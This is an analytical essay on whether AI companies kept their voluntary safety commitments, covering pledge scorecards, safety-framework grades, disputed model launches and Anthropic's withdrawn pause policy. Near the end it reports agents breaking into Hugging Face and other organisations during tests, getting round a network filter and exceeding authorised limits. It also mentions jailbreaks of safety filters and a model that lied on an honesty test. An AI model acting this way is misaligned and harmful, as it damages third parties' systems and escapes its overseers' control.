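The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

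Averages for the eight commitments differed even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers, with outside experts | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
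| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result. Security for model weights comes last on either of the paper's two averages, which differ because the paper treats Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir gets zero, as in the text, and 23 per cent if it gets full marks, as in the table of scores.

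Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers listed in the commitments, or that they had shared non-public information with the government. Companies seem to have been more reliable at keeping, or at least documenting, the commitments that suited their business.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish such evidence, so a company could keep the other seven commitments privately and still score badly. This is most likely for weight security, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models, so they had few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points for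 weight security, so other developers could presumably have disclosed more.

Anthropic ranked second overall but scored zero on the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges, which requires little beyond ordinary business. The zero probably reflects a lack of suitable documents more than a lack of activity.

A company may also have done less than its score suggests. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The average of 53 per cent therefore means that an outsider with time and patience could find evidence for about half of what companies had promised, not that companies kept about half their promises.

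### The Seoul promise to publish

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they required a document by a deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. The text also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies could change their approach later, but had to explain why publicly.

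Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) counts the other eight as having failed to honour the commitment. The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

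Some sources count fewer than eight companies. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither among its twelve, so eight is the better figure for companies that did not deliver what they had promised.

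In June 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none. Sixteen months after the deadline, two in five signatories had not published a framework. But all five of the companies usually called frontier developers had, and the commitments were mainly about their models.

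### What the published frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, grouped under finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Each criterion had a checklist and was scored from 0 to 100 per cent. Commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". One researcher scored each framework on the first three groups and another on governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

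Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent for the version of its policy in force in 2025. OpenAI scored 33 per cent and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. The median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had listed. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, a right that METR and others were still negotiating a year later.

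These marks are low partly because the researchers used a high standard, which they call aspirational. They took it from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice. One author, Simeon Campos, had criticized responsible scaling policies in 2023 for lacking exactly these features, and the criteria adapt a proposal on which he was the lead writer. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The paper discloses this, and publishes the quotation and reasoning behind every score so that readers can check them.

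Another figure in the study depends much less on what one thinks of the standard. The researchers took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and calculated that a single framework combining all the best provisions would score 54 per cent, three times the median. An advocate could therefore ask a typical company for a far better framework using only provisions that at least one developer had already accepted. One company might not accept all of them together, since each may have picked the provisions it found easiest to accept. But it is hard to argue from these documents that developers were already promising as much as they could.

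The grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, are more recent and less detailed. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and graded each from A to F in six areas, including its safety framework. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey, so the overall grade partly measures their willingness to cooperate with the institute.

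The table shows how nine companies did on the White House commitments, how SaferAI scored the content of their frameworks in 2025, and how the institute's panel graded that content in 2026.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
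| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |

The percentages in the two middle columns measure different things, so the difference between OpenAI's two figures does not mean it got worse. The institute's rankings are similar to SaferAI's, but both use the same four headings for frameworks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had designed their methods separately.

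SaferAI's results also raise doubts about whether the twelve companies that met the Seoul requirement to publish kept their other commitments. The companies had promised thresholds that people could check, but Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. They also found that several commitments became weaker without a clear justification, although the companies had promised to explain changes.

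### Three launches and three explanations

Neither grading shows whether a company follows its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from comparing a company's rules with what it publishes when it launches a model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases documented by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks broken and altered safety policies.

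OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring models with that classification to have safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to test whether a model met the autonomy condition.

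In the same month Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but Google published none at the launch. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start.

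The case against Google is the weakest of the three. SaferAI notes in its grading that Google DeepMind never committed to publishing its evaluation results. Google may therefore have kept the literal terms of its promise if the further tests took place before the launch, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they did.

xAI has the worst record. In February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, it published a draft framework made up largely of placeholders, and it produced a fuller version only in August. In between, it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report their test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues also note that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version left them out.

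The August version did contain one clear rule, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

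All three companies answered that the rule did not cover the model in question. Any of them could be right, and even a carefully written rule will leave some cases unclear. But each company was interpreting a rule it had written itself, with a product ready to launch. If OpenAI and Google read their rules correctly, an outside arbiter would have helped them too, because critics would have had less reason to suspect them.

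The Midas Project looks for failures, so its cases can't show how often companies keep their promises. It also tracks promises that companies weaken or withdraw. A company that does this before breaking a promise has not technically violated it. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold.

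### Compared with what?

This record can be read as evidence that voluntary promises fail. Two in five Seoul signatories missed a deadline they had accepted, the published frameworks are mostly vague, and companies set aside clear rules when a launch was at stake. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had created a lasting alternative.

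Even vague promises may have achieved more than no promises would have. Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks. Nine more signatories have published one since, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have published none. Even xAI's placeholder draft suggests that the deadline put some pressure on the company to publish. Critics could tell that xAI had exceeded its honesty threshold only because xAI had published one.

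The low scores don't show which of these readings is right, because they describe signatories at one moment. That would require the comparison King and Lenox made for the chemical industry, between members and non-members, before and after the promise. In a made-up example, signatories' average on the 30 White House questions rises from 45 per cent in mid-2023 to 69 at the end of 2024, while the average for similar companies that didn't sign rises from 30 to 44. Signatories improve by 24 points, but they would probably have gained 14 of those anyway, so the promise added about 10. If both groups had improved by 24 points, the promise would have had no effect.

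Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed and no group of non-signatories for comparison. They recommend that companies report six months after signing, partly to show whether signing changed what the companies did. Researchers could still estimate rough starting scores by applying the same questions to archived web pages from early 2023. They would have to choose the comparison group carefully, since companies that were already improving may have been more willing to sign.

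The institute's grades for safety frameworks allow a small comparison. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul but published no framework. Z.ai got a D-, the same grade as Alibaba, and Mistral got an F, the same as DeepSeek, though neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed. Signing without publishing a framework seems to have made no difference to the grade, but four companies are too few to prove this. Other factors also complicate the comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues, Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed a separate Chinese pledge to test their models before release, and the institute thinks the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect their country's regulation.

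The Seoul record suggests that companies keep some kinds of promise better than others. Most signatories eventually produced a document, and anyone could check whether they had. They did much worse at setting measurable thresholds, which took judgement and could later block a launch. The voluntary commitments may not account for all of the progress, because the institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. Those laws don't explain xAI's February 2025 draft as easily, since the European code and the Californian law that call for such frameworks both came later that year.

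Doing better than silence is also a low standard, since a pledge's effect on legislators matters as well as its effect on signatories.

Some of the chief executives who met Trump did not sign the September 2026 accord, so researchers could properly compare signatories with non-signatories. They could record now which companies already have outside audits, internal controls and board oversight of safety, then check both groups again a year later.

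## What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic came first or second in all three of those gradings, and its 2023 promise to stop scaling when its safeguards fell behind was probably the most burdensome commitment any developer had made. If asking for what a company will accept can secure a burdensome promise, it should have worked with Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026 and had never paused under it.

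### The promise and its exceptions

In its old policy, as quoted by GovAI, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Because the commitment covered training as well as release, it could have stopped work even on a model that would never be released.

The commitment to pause always had an exception. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press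 the American government to regulate.

GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the exception in the old policy still required another developer to cross a threshold first, and assumed that Anthropic would add little to the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic can cross a threshold before anyone else does.

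| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic pauses training and release | Anthropic explains publicly why the benefits justify the risk |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic starts from a high standard and may lower it | Anthropic starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead |
| Theft of weights by states | Anthropic must protect against it at higher levels of capability | Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against it |
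| Future safeguards | The policy covers two levels beyond current models | The policy covers one |

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

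The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep at least its existing level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For instance, it recommends that a developer whose models can automate AI research be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use them to cause a catastrophe.

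Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. One goal is experimental research into stopping the best-equipped attackers. Another is a central record of all important development work, which AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

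Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If it concludes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such a report. These rules preserve some of the candour that METR's escape clause required.

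Outside review of the reports is required only in rare cases. Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirement should ideally start earlier, and says the drafters did not have time to refine it. He adds that reviewers without ties to Anthropic may be hard to find, because many of its employees have friends at AI safety nonprofits and could become major donors to those nonprofits.

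An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, but it does not commit to delaying for this.

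The appendix does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. That is also when the public would most want something to slow development. Even in the two situations it does cover, Anthropic may lack the evidence to know that it has to delay. Karnofsky admits that a company can learn little about its competitors' safeguards or about models they use only internally.

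### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy three more times, twice in April 2026 and once in May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is a statement of intent, and an outsider could hardly show that Anthropic hadn't considered a pause. The later versions also give the trust more power over outside reviews.

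Anthropic also redefined its thresholds. Its models now count as highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also count if AI progress has doubled in speed, or seems about to, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

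Anthropic made its threshold for new biological weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources and some expertise make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon only had to be as destructive as COVID-19. The new definition may be better, but outsiders tracking whether Anthropic's models are getting closer to the threshold now have to account for changes in the threshold too.

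### What the old policy did inside the company

Most of the evidence on how the old policy worked comes from Karnofsky, who has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his job there and his marriage to its president. One commenter on his post was astonished that other critics had written at length without mentioning this. His account is more believable because it includes several failures, some of them his own, but outsiders can't check most of it.

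He considers resistance to misuse the clearest success. Researchers prioritized "Constitutional Classifiers", filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 protections and published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. The report didn't forbid changes, but when staff later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update, which discouraged bad changes.

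Habryka doubted that this had achieved much. He thought anyone could jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of effort, which would hardly hinder someone building a biological weapon. Another commenter replied that his main example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters were not yet meant to stop. A member of the team behind that example then said the team had later bypassed the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the weakness had since been fixed. An attacker who needs many attempts also gives the company more chances to notice. The policy therefore seems to have created a modest but real obstacle.

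The results for security were mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and put much of the effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes very large files such as model weights harder to steal. But employees disagreed about what level 3 required. Some thought Anthropic had to prevent theft even by technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover theft by such people, in which case Anthropic would probably have met it without the new limits.

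Beyond level 3, staff understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. In announcing the new version, Anthropic noted that the research institute RAND had described its own highest standard of weight security as "currently not possible". Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline moved.

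These requirements created what Karnofsky calls "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models were below the threshold or that their safeguards were on track. He concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The drafters had instead based the requirements on what would make the risk low, as Campos wanted companies to do.

The commenter aysja drew a different lesson from the same evidence, arguing that a company may be unfit to govern itself if it feels pressure to misjudge its models whenever an honest answer would hurt the company. Removing that penalty also leaves Anthropic free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

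He is probably right that staff can write more honestly about a danger when nothing drastic follows, but the report then has less effect on what the company does. Anthropic could also have kept the commitment to pause and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the problem of biased judgement, but not that of competitors who keep developing their models during a pause.

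### The grey zone

The 2023 design assumed that a model would cross a recognisable line, and that the developer would then add safeguards or stop, and use its evidence to persuade governments to act. In practice there were two lines. A model crosses the first when its developer can no longer show that the risk is low, and the second when the developer can show that the risk is high. Karnofsky's "grey zone" is the wide gap between them.

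Anthropic struggled to establish how dangerous its models were in biology. The models eventually passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were harmless. But a model can pass those tests and still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Better evidence requires people doing real laboratory work, and by the time such a study ends, the company has a more powerful model. Anthropic added the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, then found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for others to do the same.

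Suppose a developer reaches the first line in January and the second 18 months later. A strict policy stops it in January. Its rivals keep building during those 18 months, and it can't show them or any government why they should stop too. Karnofsky thinks that in the politics of early 2026 such a company would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading company can most credibly propose ending the race, but a company that has stopped soon loses its lead.

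This is a strong argument against pausing automatically at the first line, but a weaker one against ever pausing. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have moved others to act. Karnofsky accepts that this might be true in some circumstances, and says he has a private document describing them. Habryka asked him to publish it. Without it, outsiders can't know what would persuade Karnofsky to recommend a pause.

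The width of the grey zone also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a law required developers to show that a model was safe, failing to show it would be enough to stop them, and nobody would need to reach the second line. Aysja thought the difficulty of measuring the risk made the situation worse than in 2023, since companies were closer to dangerous systems and knew less than they had hoped. Aysja found it perverse to respond by promising less. Karnofsky agreed that the politics had got worse, but thought the technical outlook had improved somewhat. He rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always less reckless.

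### Was it a promise?

Karnofsky says he expected from the start that the policy would undergo large changes. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Habryka's complaint is mainly about how that impression arose. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold them to it. In one public exchange, a critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the "conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it.

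After the change, Hubinger said he had been describing what the text required and had not claimed it would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing messages, then rewrites the policy a week later and shares them. The comparison seems fair, because the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and the wording mattered only as an indication of that. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from this criticism, saying he had been clear and consistent in their dealings.

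Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely conceded the point. In replies that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that staff in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement, included himself in the criticism, and said that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. He also said that early discussion of a policy like the new one had been widely accessible to staff since January 2025. Employees could therefore see that the promise might be dropped for more than a year while it was still publicly posted on Anthropic's website.

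It is harder to say how many people relied on the commitment. Habryka recalls warning people that if American companies built very powerful AI, China would steal it. They would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing that, so the theft must be preventable. If he remembers these conversations correctly, the promise affected what people thought about competition with China as well as what they thought of Anthropic. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in such claims, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans based on those promises.

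Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz preferred that Anthropic abandon the promise openly rather than break it quietly later, and he thanked the company for its honesty. He still thought it had broken a promise, and that people should trust its new ones less. He thought Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things rather than that it is committed to them.

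Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume that a looser policy is a betrayal. This is reasonable advice for improving a policy, but it is hard to reconcile with his own account of why policies work, which relies on companies being embarrassed to fall short of what they have announced. If they can lower the target without embarrassment, they have less reason to work hard to meet it. Mowshowitz similarly argued that public anger at a broken commitment was the only thing enforcing it.

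GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could have honored the promise and fallen behind, or left it in place and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added. They preferred a third option, dropping the promise and explaining why. They also named promises that Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. As for other companies, the reviewers mainly worried that they would copy the retreat without adding the new reports.

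### The pauses of August and September 2026

Karnofsky does not believe any frontier developer will pause or slow down significantly on its own "on the basis of this sort of policy". Within seven months after he wrote this, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

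For two weeks, OpenAI also halted the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It announced the halt on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer. OpenAI classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It later said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

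The widest pause came in September. OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got round a network filter, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It set no end date but said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

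Incidents explain most of this. OpenAI's decision of 7 August came closest to a pause caused by a written threshold, but even that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. It covered only work without the stricter controls, and Astra reached customers 27 days later. Karnofsky was thinking of pauses that might last years, so this decision does not refute his claim as he made it. The September pause had no fixed limit and could be more significant, but it also followed an incident.

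His broader case for dropping the promise looks weaker. He had argued that a company which stopped alone would seem alarmist, because it could not demonstrate the danger. An incident makes the danger clear, since anyone can understand that an agent has broken into somebody else's computers. It also gives the company something specific to fix, such as its containment, and that work can be finished in weeks. The higher levels of Anthropic's old policy had no such end point.

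Anthropic's pause complicates both sides' arguments. It happened after the company had dropped its general promise to pause, and none of the three scenarios in its appendix covers a model that breaks into other organisations. The old promise was in force for more than two years and never led to a pause. This fits Habryka's view that the decision always rested with the company's leaders, though the company may not have faced comparable incidents in those years. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic's pause, a few weeks without some of its training environments, probably doesn't meet that standard.

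These episodes suggest that developers might keep a promise to stop a particular kind of training if an agent escapes its test environment during it, and to resume only after an outside evaluator confirms the repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown that they can tolerate a pause of a few weeks, so the request would be demanding but feasible. It would work only for dangers that give a survivable warning, and a model that helps someone release a biological weapon may not give one.

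## Whether stricter demands would drive developers away

Developers would probably tolerate a request for another short pause, but their response is harder to predict if advocates demand something no developer has yet accepted. The strategy of keeping developers engaged assumes that such a demand would make them cooperate less.

A developer that dislikes a demand can refuse to sign, stop giving testers access to its models, leave the jurisdiction, or use its money and influence to defeat the demand's supporters. If a company refuses to sign a code that only explains how to comply with a law, it must still obey the law. If it shuts out testers, the public loses information that nobody else can supply. If it leaves Britain, British customers lose a product but could still be exposed to a pathogen that someone abroad makes with the same model. Political resistance can do the most lasting damage,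 because it affects which laws can pass later.

### Threats to leave Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman told journalists that OpenAI would try to comply with the rules but would "cease operations" in the EU if it couldn't. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, he called the draft over-regulation and said he had heard that it would be "pulled back". Thierry Breton, the EU's single market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", as quoted in ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies". Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave.

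The Decoder (2023) dismissed the threat because leaving would have meant giving up a market of more than 500 million people to Google. OpenAI has stayed in Europe and later signed the code that accompanies the Act. But Altman's remark was conditional and referred to a draft. OpenAI's conduct shows that it could accept the final rules, but not how it would have responded to stricter ones.

Companies can also partly withdraw from a market by launching products there late or not at all. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, noted that Google introduced AI-generated search summaries in the United States in May 2024 and was extending them to more than 100 countries, but not to Europe. Fortune (2025) listed similar delays at Meta, Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI, whose video tool Sora was unavailable in the EU and Britain after its global launch. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspected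 the companies of slowing their launches to make a political point.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on how often developers delay or withhold releases. It compares EU and UK launch dates with those in the United States for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26 and 15 per cent respectively. Delays have become rarer over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. This decline is somewhat at odds with Euronews' report that companies increasingly cite European rules as the main reason for late launches.

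Regulation seems to have caused most of the delays. GovAI found 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. GovAI had to infer companies' reasons from public sources, so a company that blamed regulation for a delay it wanted anyway could have misled it.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforces its version more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. In 2024, Meta decided to withhold its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU but had no plan to withhold them from Britain. It told Axios that British regulators had been clearer. If that was its real reason, asking for a strict but precise rule might drive away fewer developers than asking for a milder but unclear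 one. Withdrawals can also be temporary. *EU Loosens AI Regulations* reports that Meta adjusted promptly when the EU announced it would ease its rules.

A threat to leave is more believable in a smaller market. Ritchie and colleagues think that EU rules are more likely than British ones to shape companies' conduct worldwide, because companies would lose far more customers by leaving the EU. They recommend that Britain base its requirements on what many developers already do. This would make departures unlikely, but nobody would find out how much more the companies would have accepted.

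### California's SB 1047

California has more leverage than Britain over companies with their headquarters and much of their staff in the state. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. As Brookings described the amended version, each developer would have to write its own safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, submit to a yearly outside audit and be able to shut its model down. The bill would have made much of what companies had promised voluntarily legally binding, and added the audit requirement.

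Opponents of the bill predicted that developers would leave California. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move away. The California Chamber of Commerce was leading a coalition against the bill. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

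OpenAI never wrote that it would itself leave. It introduced itself as a San Francisco company and argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the dangers concern national security. It did not name any safeguard it could not provide.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the prediction of an exodus a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was based. The Nation (2024) made the same point and noted that California had the world's fifth-largest economy. A company that moved its offices to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Engineers might still have left if they thought investors would go elsewhere, but neither OpenAI's letter nor Lofgren's quoted warning explained how the bill would cause this.

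Anthropic also objected, particularly to letting the state punish a developer before any harm had occurred, but it asked for changes. On 15 August Wiener amended the bill in response to industry advice. Bustamante reports that Wiener removed a proposed state Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. According to Brookings, the most significant amendment restricted when the attorney general could sue. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it.

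Anthropic took little offence at an unwelcome demand and responded by bargaining. This matters because asking for a safeguard carries different risks from insisting on it. In a made-up example, a strict safeguard would prevent 10 units of harm and a modest one 4, and a company will certainly accept the modest one if nobody asks for more. If it rejects the strict one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being annoyed enough to reject the modest one too. Asking for the strict safeguard first is then worthwhile if the chance of acceptance is more than about 6 per cent. If a refusal always ended the relationship, that chance would have to exceed 40 per cent. The case for modest requests therefore depends heavily on how easily developers take offence.

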